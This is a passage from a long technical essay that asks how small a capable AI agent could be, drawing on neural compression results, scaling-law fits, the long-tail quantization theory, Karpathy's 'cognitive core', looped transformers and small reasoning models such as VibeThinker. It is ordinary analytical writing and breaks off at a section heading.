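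By contrast, the earlier version of *nncp* described in *NNCP v2* (Bellard, 2021) is a single transformer. It implements prequential coding. The compressor and decompressor train identical networks as they go, so the archive never has to contain the trained parameters. Bellard's larger network had 187 million parameters, which would take up 374 MB at 16 bits each, while the compressed text took up only 112 MB.

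The transformer learned slowly from a single pass, so Bellard regularly retrained it on text it had already processed, for the equivalent of 20 passes. This adds nothing to the compressed file, because the decompressor already has that text. But the compressor and decompressor must use identical hardware and software to keep their networks the same.

Starting from scratch is a disadvantage with short files. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reports that *nncp* compresses the 152 KB text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 3.96 bits per byte, which is worse than *gzip*, while *cmix* compresses it to 1.63.

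### Counting the weights of a pretrained model

Nacrith, Tacconelli's own program, avoids this disadvantage by starting with a trained language model of 135 million parameters. It also uses a simpler model that learns which word fragments tend to follow one another in the document. Nacrith compresses *Alice* to 0.918 bits per byte and the first 100 MB of Wikipedia to 11,737,280 bytes, or 0.9389 bits per byte. *cmix* compresses the same Wikipedia text to 14.6 MB.

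Part of this success comes from more precise arithmetic coding. The coder must give each of the model's 49,152 possible tokens some share of the interval, however unlikely the token is, or it couldn't encode that token. When the coder divided the interval into 65,536 steps, these minimum shares took up three-quarters of it and added about 2 bits per token. With 16.8 million steps, they add about 0.004 bits.

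However, Nacrith's decompressor needs about 500 MB of weights, five times the size of the original text, which brings the total to roughly 512 MB. Leaving them out is reasonable for someone who already has the model, but not for measuring how much information it takes to reproduce the text. The problem is much larger with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model of 70 billion parameters. According to Tacconelli, it compresses enwik9 to 83 MB (0.664 bits per byte) but has 140 GB of weights.

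Tsai (2026), in *Revisiting Data Compression with Language Modeling*, includes the weights. He compressed enwik9 with several small language models after rounding their parameters to different precisions. These are some of his results in megabytes:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compressed text | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 85 | 2,472 | 2,557 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 93 | 463 | 556 |
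| SmolLM-135M | 16 | 114 | 269 | 383 |
| SmolLM-135M | 3 | 129 | 51 | 180 |
| SmolLM-135M | 2 | 257 | 34 | 291 |

His best total, 180 MB, is smaller than the *xz* archive but 63 per cent larger than the *fx2-cmix* archive. Rounding the same model to 2 bits saves another 17 MB of weights but adds 128 MB to the compressed text.

At 3 bits, the larger Llama model compresses the gigabyte of text to 36 MB less than SmolLM does, but its weights take up 412 MB more. If it saved as much on every gigabyte, it would make up for its larger weights after about 11 GB of text. Delétang and colleagues point out that the size of a dataset limits how large a model is worth using to compress it. SmolLM's lower total on one gigabyte doesn't mean that the larger model's extra parameters are useless, because many of them may hold information that isn't in this gigabyte.

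### What the remaining 110 MB contains

A lossless compressor has to reproduce an encyclopaedia's facts along with its choice of words, spelling mistakes, web addresses and layout codes. If an author was equally likely to write "began" or "started", recording the choice takes one bit, the same as recording the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question about history. Arithmetic coding combines these bits into one total that doesn't separate facts from wording. A program could save space by replacing the original wording with its own, but the compression would no longer be lossless, and somebody would have to judge whether the meaning was preserved.

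No one has measured how much of the 110 MB is knowledge. Fraser (2026) says in *The Hutter Prize* that we don't know whether the winning programs are learning syntax, semantics or just formatting.

Pretrained models give a rough indication. Llama-3.2-1B compresses the text to 85 MB and Chinchilla to 83 MB, so at least 25 MB of the record archive describes things that a predictor trained on more text could have predicted. Chinchilla has more than 50 times as many parameters as Llama but saves only another 2 MB, which suggests to me that most of the rest is arbitrary wording, formatting and facts too obscure for either model. But the two models differ in age and training, and both processed at most about 2,000 tokens at a time in these tests, which makes their predictions worse. On the other hand, they may have memorised some of the wording if their training data included these articles.

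Another rough estimate relies on Allen-Zhu and Li's guess that Wikipedia and textbooks contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. If enwik9 has about 125 million words, it would contain less than 88 million bits of knowledge, or 11 MB, a tenth of the archive's size.

### What this implies for a few megabytes

No known method comes close to fitting enwik9 into 10 MB, and even Chinchilla's 83 MB, which excludes the model's weights, is about eight times too large. But a finished agent doesn't need to recite an encyclopaedia word for word, or even know most of its facts, since no adult knows the details of every small town and minor battle. It does need skills that an encyclopaedia hardly describes, such as following a conversation or noticing that a plan has gone wrong. So the 110 MB is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the agent's size.

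The results are more informative about programs that learn. A 240 KB decompressor can start with a dictionary and a few rules about English and Wikipedia, and learn to predict an encyclopaedia at 0.88 bits per byte. Programs of this size can also handle files that their programmers have never seen. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) limited decompressors to 1 MB and kept some of its sixteen test files hidden. It received 117 valid entries, and the organisers tested a selection of them on four further large datasets, where several matched or beat established compressors. All these programs only predict, so the results show that a small program can learn many regularities, but not that it can reason with them.

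A contest that OpenAI held in March 2026 is more relevant to how small a finished agent could be, because its size limit counted the trained model but not the training text. *Parameter Golf*, an account of the contest, reports that entrants had to fit the best language model they could into 16,000,000 bytes after ten minutes of training on eight H100 chips. Over six weeks, the entries progressed from gibberish to coherent text. That is still far short of adult competence, but the models also had very little training time.

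### Whether better compression means more intelligence

The Hutter Prize exists because Hutter believes compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. To compress data, a program has to find regularities in it, which is what scientists do when they look for compact models. Wikipedia covers a large part of human knowledge, so its best possible compressor would have to "understand" all of that knowledge. File sizes are also much easier to measure than intelligence. Delétang and colleagues likewise say a model that compresses well generalises well.

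These arguments are theoretical, and neither source compares how well programs compress with how well they do on tests of knowledge or reasoning. Yang and colleagues' correlation is evidence of a link between compression and performance, but recognising images is a much narrower ability than general intelligence.

Which program compresses better also depends on the file. On enwik9, *fx2-cmix* does slightly better than SmolLM-135M, even if the model's weights aren't counted in the compressed size. On *Alice*, Nacrith, which uses a newer model of the same size, does far better than *cmix*. A pretrained model has an advantage on a short text, especially if it saw the book in training. On enwik9, *fx2-cmix* has a gigabyte to learn from. A ranking on one file therefore can't show which program is more intelligent in general.

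Fraser also suspects that recent entries are heavily tuned to enwik9, since winning programs often exploit its XML tags and other conventions. He adds that deep understanding of a text takes a complex model, which adds more bits than it saves. For example, if a component that follows the argument of an article took up 5 MB and improved compression of the text by 2 per cent, it would save only 2.2 MB, making the total larger.

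A 240 KB decompressor is too small to store much of a gigabyte, so tuning can't explain most of the compression. I would therefore treat the ninefold reduction as good evidence of learning. But I would treat a new record as very weak evidence of greater intelligence, because successive records differ by only 1 to 2 per cent and a short rule about Wikipedia's formatting can save a lot of space.

AIXI favours the shortest explanation that fits its experience. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, objects to the principle itself, arguing that an agent should instead favour the *weakest* set of rules that fits, meaning the one that applies to the widest range of tasks. Suppose a learner has only seen bishops move two squares in chess. "Bishops move two squares diagonally" is shorter than "bishops move any number of squares diagonally until something blocks them", but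 the longer rule is correct. It is also weaker in Bennett's sense, because it applies in more games.

Bennett gives a formal proof that maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient for maximising intelligence, while minimising description length isn't necessary. He also reports experiments in which choosing rules by weakness worked substantially better than choosing them by length. But he defines intelligence as the ability to generalise and formalises it in terms of weakness, so only readers who accept his definition will find the proof convincing. His experiments compare the two criteria within his own formal model of tasks, not in programs that compress text. He acknowledges that his kind of intelligence takes a lot of computation.

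Bennett favours a definition under which a more intelligent learner needs less information to become skilled. For programs like *nncp*, the size of the compressed file partly measures this. They encode each symbol before learning from it, so a faster learner produces a smaller file. A pretrained model's score doesn't measure it in the same way, because the score leaves out the data the model was trained on.

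If Bennett is right, a learner that always chooses the shortest explanation will sometimes choose badly. That would be a reason to change its rule for choosing, but the change wouldn't make the learner any larger, since a rule that prefers weak explanations can be as short as one that prefers short explanations.

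## Reading scaling curves: what extra parameters buy

Larger language models predict text better than smaller ones, and the improvement is regular enough to fit a formula, which researchers call a scaling law. Developers use scaling laws to estimate how well an expensive model will do before they train it. The same formulas can estimate how much worse a model would predict text if it were shrunk to a few megabytes, but they don't explain why extra parameters help. A small program can do without many of those parameters if they mostly hold rare facts, but not if good reasoning depends on them.

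### The formula and a calculation for 10 MB

The most widely used scaling law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss (the average of −ln p over the tokens a model has to predict), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term with N is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss that comes from limited data. Both shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow. What remains is the floor E, the part of the text that nobody could predict.

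Jared Kaplan's team published an earlier version of this law in 2020, in which the effects of size and data depended on each other. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann's team at DeepMind replaced it with the sum above, known as the Chinchilla law. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*). The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from the Hoffmann team's work.

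However, the published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the results. Their fit agreed with Hoffmann's other methods. Schaeffer and colleagues then found that the models' parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

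The newest refit partly returns to Kaplan. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raise the two shrinking terms to a power together:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. Videau and colleagues got values of k from 0.31 to 0.45 on their two main sets of training runs, which means extra data helps a large model more than a small one. On three large models they left out of one fit, the new formula's average error was 0.7 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the Chinchilla law. On Hoffmann's original measurements, the two formulas did about equally well.

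For their own training runs, the Chinchilla law has E = 1.75, A = 500, α = 0.34, B = 710 and β = 0.31. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens should therefore have a loss of

1.75 + 500/(10^9)^0.34 + 710/(2 × 10^10)^0.31 = 1.75 + 0.44 + 0.45 = 2.64.

The same calculation for 10 million parameters, or 10 MB at 8 bits each, gives:

| Formula | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 million parameters, unlimited text |
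|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 2.64 | 4.29 | 3.83 |
| Videau and colleagues' law | 2.64 | 4.36 | 4.31 |

A loss of 2.64 is equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.3 to choosing among more than 70. The formulas agree on this but differ on whether more text would help the small model. Under the Chinchilla law it would help noticeably, but under the newer law it would hardly help because the model is too small to use it.

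These are long extrapolations, since the smallest model in the fit has 134 million parameters, 13 times as many as the 10 MB model. The calculation also uses rounded constants. In Hoffmann's smallest model, the table that represents each of 32,168 tokens by 512 numbers takes up 16.5 million parameters, so a 10 MB model would need a smaller vocabulary or fewer numbers per token. In an analysis cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, counting the table's parameters raised the size exponent α from 0.135 to 0.366. With the higher exponent, shrinking a model a hundredfold multiplies the size term by 5.4 instead of 1.9.

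The constants also depend on which models researchers train. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the standard procedure searches from every point on a grid of starting values (4,500 for five constants) and keeps the best fit. That fit can still predict poorly outside the data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the Chinchilla law to two selections of runs on Wikipedia text, and A is 4.26 million for one and 239 for the other. The floor is uncertain too, and Videau and colleagues got 1.75 with one formula and 1.14 with the other because none of their models was large enough to come near it.

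### A long tail of rare items

One explanation for the curve is that predicting text takes an enormous number of separate facts and skills, most of which are rarely useful. A larger model has room for more of them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call these items *quanta*. A quantum might be a single fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. They assume that a network learns the most useful items first and that usefulness follows Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few words make up much of a text while most words are rare. The scaling law then follows in four steps:

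1. A fraction p_k = c·k^−(α+1) of all predictions depends on the kth most common item, where c makes the fractions add up to 1.
2. A network that has learned the n most common items still does badly on the rest, so its loss above the floor is proportional to the sum of p_k over every k greater than n.
3. That sum is close to the integral of c·x^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is (c/α)·n^−α.
4. If each item takes up C parameters, then n = N/C, and the loss above the floor is proportional to N^−α.

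Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for six models in the Pythia family, leaving out a seventh that didn't fit the curve. With that exponent, the thousand most common items would cover about 46 per cent of predictions, a million would cover 70 per cent and a billion 83 per cent.

At 2 bits per parameter, one of Minsky's 300-bit knowledge units takes up 150 parameters. By this rough estimate, a 10 MB network would hold about 67,000 items and cover 62 per cent of predictions, while Mistral Large 4 would hold 7 billion and cover 85 per cent. The larger model would hold about 100,000 times as many items but cover less than 1.5 times as many predictions. However, a network could cover most ordinary text and still be incompetent, just as a doctor who recognises only the most common diseases would diagnose most patients correctly but be dangerous to the rest.

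Hutter had already derived a similar law for data in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). In his model, a learner gets an item right if the item has appeared at least once in training. The chance that item k is missing from D examples is (1 − p_k)^D, so the expected error is

Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D,

which falls roughly as D^(−α/(1+α)) when the items follow Zipf's law. If all the items were equally common, learning would finish much sooner. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the unlearned share of K such items as e^(−D/K), so a learner with a thousand of them would miss less than 1 per cent after 5,000 examples. The paper adds that researchers studying how people debug, assemble and repair things had independently found the same exponent as Hutter.

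### How well the long tail fits real models

Michaud and colleagues first tested their theory on 500 artificial tasks, some of which came up far more often than others. In each task, a network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. As the networks grew, they went from failing a task to solving it quite suddenly, and they generally learned the more frequent tasks first. The average loss still fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of these jumps.

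In real language, a model's prediction of a particular token usually improves a little at each of several model sizes. This suggests that the prediction depends on many items, or that models don't learn separate items at all. Michaud and colleagues also sorted 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24, while the theory predicts 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is too imprecise to test the theory well.

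The theory also links the size curve to the data curve, which allows a stricter test. If the exponent for size is a, the exponent for data should be a/(1+a), which is always smaller. In Videau and colleagues' fit to their own models, the exponents are about 0.23 for size and 0.20 for data (each is the constant in the formula multiplied by k), and the theory predicts 0.18 for data. In their fit to a larger set of runs, the exponents are 0.13 for size and 0.16 for data, which contradicts the prediction because the data exponent is larger. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with longer training, and proposes an alternative in which the two exponents are equal. I think the long tail is probably a large part of the explanation, but the simple version of the theory, with independent items of equal size, is wrong.

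A long tail can consist of cases that a program could compute instead of storing. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) shows that the frequencies of positions in the board games Connect Four and Pentago also follow a power law. An agent with enough time could work out the right move in a rare position from the rules.

### Concepts that several languages share

Larger models may also form more general concepts, so that what they learn in one setting helps them in another. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and looked inside it for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language, followed by one for largeness, which the model then translated into the language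 of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

A model that learned separately in each of 30 languages that small and large are opposites would have to store the relation 30 times, so sharing it saves space. This may be one reason larger models have shorter codes at the same loss. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one path that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit. This also saves space, because a table for adding any two two-digit numbers would need 8,100 entries.

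Anthropic also asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it represented Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose found no such intermediate answers in their far smaller networks, but the methods and training data were too different to show that size was the reason.

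The evidence that larger models share more features between languages comes from a comparison with one smaller model. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and may create some of the patterns it finds. The amount of sharing also depends on the text. In preliminary results that Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report in *Circuits Updates*, English and French versions of a paragraph shared more features in the last sentence than in the first. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages. Their result confirms that models share concepts between languages, but it doesn't show that a small network can't.

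### Gwern's hypothesis about oversized networks

A third possibility is that size mainly helps a network during training, as pruning and distillation suggest. The essayist Gwern Branwen takes this idea much further in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative proposal that he labels "unlikely".

He starts from *grokking*, an effect in small networks that learn simple arithmetic. These networks first memorise their training examples and get almost every new problem wrong. If training continues long enough, they sometimes learn a general method that solves new problems too. Grokking is more likely when the training procedure keeps pushing the parameters towards zero, because memorising is easier with large parameters.

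Gwern hypothesises that ordinary language models learn a mixture of memorised text and shortcuts because that is the nearest solution that works. He thinks the general method is much further away, and that only a vastly oversized network can reach it gradually from a small amount of data. He suggests training a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on a varied collection of about 100 million words. The *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, would repeatedly rise and fall. Each rise would push the network out of an easy solution, and each fall would let it settle into a better one. Once the network had found the general method, its builders could prune it to a much smaller size and teach it more facts.

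Gwern argues that this would explain some odd differences between people and language models. People have something like 100 trillion connections in their brains and forget nearly everything they read, yet they cope better with unfamiliar problems than models that can repeat whole pages. But these differences could have many other causes, and Gwern knows of essentially no research on training language models of this size. He also gives no size for the pruned network, so the hypothesis is as consistent with a general reasoner of 10 GB as with one of 10 MB.

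Gwern proposes a cheaper test with arithmetic. Researchers would train small models both the usual way and his way, and compare them only on the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems, where memorised answers don't help. If he is right, his models may do worse on average but improve faster on the hard problems as they grow. Researchers could then look inside them to see whether they had learned a proper method of arithmetic.

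### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations are compatible with a smooth loss curve, but they make different predictions about a few-megabyte system:

| Explanation | What a 10 MB system would be like | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Long tail | good at common things and ignorant of rare ones | smaller models fail mainly on rarer items, and giving them the missing facts removes most errors |
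| More general concepts | confused by new combinations of familiar things | small models still fail when the question contains every fact they need |
| Easier training | possibly as capable as a much larger model, if somebody finds the right parameters | shrinking a large model gives much better results than training a small one directly |

More than one explanation can be true. For instance, extra parameters might both store facts and make reasoning easier to learn. Comparing models released at different times may help to separate the explanations. If small models trained directly keep catching up with older, larger ones on a task, the older models were using more parameters than the task needed. This has happened with reasoning, but Li found no clear sign of it with obscure facts.

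Another clue is whether ability disappears gradually or suddenly as models shrink. If ability consists of many independent items, most of them rare, average performance should decline gradually, whereas skills that depend on one another could fail together. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data built from several levels of rules, on which performance follows an S-shaped curve as training data increases, improving fairly rapidly in the middle. If general reasoning improves this way with model size, it may need a minimum number of parameters, which extending a smooth curve wouldn't reveal.

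### The falling size for a fixed score

The number of parameters needed to reach a given test score has fallen quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with *capability density*, the number of parameters a model's performance would ordinarily take divided by the number it actually has. A model with one billion parameters that performs like an ordinary one with four billion has a density of 4. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), a group at Tsinghua University calculated the densities of 29 open models and found that the highest doubled about every 3.3 months.

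Mistral Large 4 is 105,000 times as large as a 10 MB model, a difference of 16.7 doublings. If density kept doubling every 3.3 months, a 10 MB model could match it in about four and a half years. Four years after that, a similarly capable model would fit into about 420 bytes, roughly the length of this paragraph. The trend must therefore stop somewhere, but we can't tell where from the densities of 29 models.

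A scaling law describes models trained with the methods available at the time, so it doesn't set a lower limit on model size. *Densing Law of LLMs* predicts that developers will keep improving the size exponent α through better data, algorithms and architecture. In Videau and colleagues' formula, raising α from 0.73 to 0.88 would give the 10-million-parameter model the same loss as the billion-parameter one, if it had unlimited text and the other constants stayed the same. No one knows how to make that change at this size, but the calculation shows how sensitive the extrapolation is to α.

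Some of the fall in size may not reflect general ability. The Tsinghua group used popular benchmarks, whose questions can leak into training data. Memorized answers take up very little room, so a tiny model could score well without most of the ability the test was meant to measure. Testing models on questions written after their training would show whether this had happened.

Distillation from larger models also makes small ones look better. It is fair to count that gain when judging a finished agent, but a student model can't always learn more from a stronger teacher. Videau and colleagues describe a separate scaling law for distillation, in which the student's loss depends on its own size, its teacher and the amount of training text. Better teachers may therefore stop helping long before the student shrinks to 10 MB. If developers choose the teacher's examples to resemble the benchmark,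 the student may also improve more on the benchmark than on other tasks.

The hardest limit on shrinking a model comes from the facts it must store. A model might have a billion parameters, with 900 million for language and reasoning and 100 million for facts that the test requires. If better methods halve the first part every 3.3 months and leave the second unchanged, the model shrinks to 172 million parameters after one year and 106 million after two. It can't get below 100 million unless it can look the facts up instead of storing them, so the first year's rapid progress towards a few megabytes would not continue.

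## Testing whether small networks can reason when facts are supplied

An agent that can look facts up doesn't need parameters to store them. Its minimum size then depends on how many parameters it needs for language and reasoning, which researchers have begun to test.

### The cognitive core

Karpathy described such an agent in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks training on internet text fills a network with knowledge and also builds small algorithms in it for continuing patterns and solving problems. He wants to remove most of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, which he calls the *cognitive core*. The core would recognise when it didn't know something and look it up.

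He suspects that the knowledge does some harm, because models fall back on it in unfamiliar situations. For *nanochat*, he wrote his own routine to synchronise eight chips, but coding assistants kept trying to replace it with PyTorch's standard one, which he had left out on purpose. He also thinks people benefit from being bad at memorising, because it forces them to look for general patterns.

When Patel asked how big the core would be, Karpathy guessed a billion parameters. Patel had expected tens of millions or fewer, since a recent model with 20 billion parameters was already much better than the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion. Karpathy replied that today's models are large mainly because internet text is so bad, and that most of their parameters are used to memorise it. Better text would allow a much smaller model, but he thought it would still need about a billion parameters,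 or perhaps a little less, to do anything interesting. He would also keep some common knowledge in the model, because it couldn't think in its head if it had to look everything up.

Karpathy's billion-parameter core would take up 1 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 500 MB at 4 bits, so it is 50 to 100 times too large for 10 MB. The low end of Patel's range would fit. Neither based his figure on a measurement.

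### Why removing the knowledge might not work

Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, finds the idea of a cognitive core appealing because a model doesn't need the parameters that store the order of the kings of England to find the most important email in an inbox. Small models have also improved a great deal. He notes that a Gemma model with 3 billion parameters gets about 65 per cent on MMLU, compared with about 44 per cent for GPT-3, which is 58 times larger.

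But he doubts that anyone can separate reasoning from knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after a lot of practice. The examples may be "load-bearing", in which case removing them from a network would remove the technique too. On the other hand, most people forget nearly all their school exercises but still remember how to do long division, so a brain, at least, seems able to keep a method without its examples.

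Goedecke also suggests that good reasoning may need broad concepts, such as "animal", that don't fit in a small network. The evidence is thin, since it comes largely from comparing one model with a smaller one.

An agent also needs knowledge to work out what to look up. Suppose a householder asks why a pipe burst overnight. The agent could read in an encyclopaedia that water expands when it freezes, but it will search for that only if it already suspects the cold. Keeping some common knowledge in the core, as Karpathy wants, partly solves this problem but makes the core larger.

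### A fair test

An experiment that could settle the matter would have four steps:

1. Train a series of networks of different sizes, from perhaps a million parameters to 10 billion, on the same text and in the same way.
2. Write new problems after the training has ended, and list the facts that each one requires.
3. Give every network the problems without help, then with the listed facts, and then with an encyclopaedia to search.
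4. Count every trained component that the system uses, including the one that does the searching, and record how much computation each answer takes.

The pattern of scores would show what the small networks lack. These numbers are invented:

| Network | No help | Facts supplied | Encyclopaedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Small, lacking only facts | 20% | 80% | 78% |
| Small, unable to find the right facts | 20% | 80% | 35% |
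| Small, unable to reason well | 20% | 30% | 25% |

The second row would support the cognitive core, and the last would count against it. The closest experiments so far each meet only some of these conditions.

### Using the same layers several times

An ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once, while a looped transformer sends the result back through the same layers. This repetition adds computation but no parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* separately tests how much knowledge looped transformers can store and how well they can use it.

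To measure storage, the researchers trained networks of 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies. Looped and ordinary networks both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so running the layers four times did not let a network store more facts.

To measure how well the networks use what they know, the researchers set them arithmetic problems modulo 23, where only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. For example, "+ × 5 7 4" means 5 × 7 + 4. That makes 39, so the answer is 16. The networks had to answer immediately, without writing down any steps. They needed very few facts for this, since a multiplication table for the numbers 0 to 22 has 529 entries of about 4.5 bits each, or 300 bytes in all. The hard part is working out the order of the operations and carrying them out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three lengths of problem:

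| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, used once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, used six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, used once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, used four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 12 layers, used once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The two looped networks did better than the 12-layer network with the same amount of computation and a quarter or a sixth of the layers. This is good evidence that a network can reason better without storing more, although it comes only from a tiny artificial world.

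Looped networks also needed fewer examples to learn questions that combine three facts about invented people. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose found that an ordinary network seems to need a second copy of its facts in later layers to answer such questions. A looped network can reuse the layers that hold the first copy.

A theorem in the paper shows how looping could speed up reasoning over long chains of facts. Each fact is a one-way link between two items, and the task is to determine whether a route leads from one item to another. In a simplified looped network, each pass can double the length of the routes found so far, so routes of 1,000 links take about ten passes instead of a thousand steps. But the network in the proof gets wider as the number of items grows, so looping saves time rather than space.

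The researchers also trained looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. On OlympiadBench, a set of difficult science problems, the smaller model scored 71.6 per cent and an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters scored 73.2. The larger looped model scored 76.4 per cent and an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored 75.3. On MMLU, extra passes raised scores more in subjects that depend on reasoning than in those that depend on knowledge.

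Looping therefore seems to cut the number of parameters needed by a factor of two or three, though the ordinary models came from a different developer and their training may explain part of the difference. The saving doesn't keep growing with more passes. Both looped models were trained with four passes, and their MMLU scores fell slightly when they used eight. A threefold saving would reduce Karpathy's billion parameters to about 330 million, or 330 MB at 8 bits each.

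### Moving facts out of the network

Looping leaves the facts in the parameters. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, moved many facts into a database during training. Normally, a network trained on "Marie Curie was born in 1867" is penalised if it fails to predict the year, so it gradually memorises it. Here, the year comes from the database and the training loss excludes it, so the network learns to look up the year instead of memorising it. Zhao and colleagues report that their models are competitive with significantly larger ones on standard benchmarks.

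*Co-LMLM* (2026) replaces the database with an index that has no fixed format. The model learns when and how to consult the index while it learns to predict text. Most systems that search for documents instead give extra text to a model that has already memorised a great deal. Such systems can show that looking things up helps, but not how little a model needs to memorise.

Models trained this way are the closest examples yet of a small reasoning core with a separate store of facts. But when a small model with a database matches a larger one without it, we can't tell how well the small model reasons, because it may have caught up only on factual questions and remain worse at everything else. Testing models of several sizes with the same database, on problems that take several steps, would separate reasoning ability from access to facts.

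Questions also differ in how clearly they identify the facts needed to answer them. "When was Marie Curie born?" names the person and the kind of fact to look up, so a small network could learn to turn it into a database query. The question about the burst pipe doesn't name freezing, so answering it takes more knowledge.

The size of the store can be misleading too. The external memory in *MLP Memory* (2025) is a neural network trained on all of the language model's training data to imitate a search tool. It isn't ordinary reference material, so its parameters count towards the core's size. An index of numerical codes calculated by a trained network is harder to classify, because the codes contain some of what that network learned.

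### Small models that solve hard problems

Researchers at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, have trained two small language models to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, describe VibeThinker-1.5B, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe its successor. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA Diamond is the exam of difficult science questions. These are the developers' own scores:

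| Model | Size at 8 bits | AIME | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 GB | 74.4 (2025) | 50.4 | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 GB | 94.3 (2026) | 89.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |

The first version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 70.0 on the same AIME that VibeThinker-1.5B took and 41.7 on HMMT. VibeThinker-1.5B scored higher on both with less than 1/400 of the parameters. But on GPQA Diamond, VibeThinker-1.5B was 20 to 40 points behind the leading models.

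Both models started as ordinary pretrained language models. For VibeThinker-3B, larger models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers discarded those that reached the wrong answer. The small model first learned to imitate the remaining solutions. It then practised by reinforcement learning, in which a program marks the model's own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Each problem had a weight of

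w = exp(−γ · D(p ‖ 0.5)),

where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even chance, and γ sets how strongly the weight depends on it. If γ is 1, a problem that the model solves in half of its attempts has a weight of 1, and one that it solves in seven attempts out of eight has a weight of 0.73. The model therefore learned most from problems at the edge of its ability.

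The VibeThinker-3B paper proposes that checkable reasoning can fit into a compact core because it reuses the same few operations, such as searching, checking and correcting mistakes. General knowledge can't shrink this way because it covers a huge number of separate facts and situations. This is close to Karpathy's proposal, and the high mathematics scores and lower GPQA scores fit it.

But the scores also fit other explanations. GPQA questions require both facts and reasoning, and Li used the same exam to show that reasoning had improved. The small models might lack facts about chemistry, or they might be worse at reasoning about it. Giving them the necessary facts with each question would help distinguish these two possibilities.

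The larger model also scored 39 points higher than the smaller one in mathematics, on HMMT, compared with 23.5 points higher on GPQA. If 1.5 billion parameters were already enough for a complete reasoning core, doubling them should have made little difference to the mathematics score. But the training also improved, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from size.

Mathematics problems don't test reasoning without knowledge either, because a contestant needs to know many theorems and standard tricks. At 2 bits per parameter, VibeThinker-3B could hold up to 750 MB of facts, while at Landauer's rate a person would retain only about 4.5 MB from training for a profession. The model has more than enough capacity to store all the mathematics in these competitions, so good results don't show that it could solve the problems without that capacity.

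Memorised answers probably don't explain the results, because VibeThinker-3B also solved 96.1 per cent of the problems it attempted from programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, shortly before its release. Its success weakens the claim that hard reasoning takes hundreds of billions of parameters, but 3 GB is still 300 times the 10 MB limit.

### Learning to reason by changing 13 numbers

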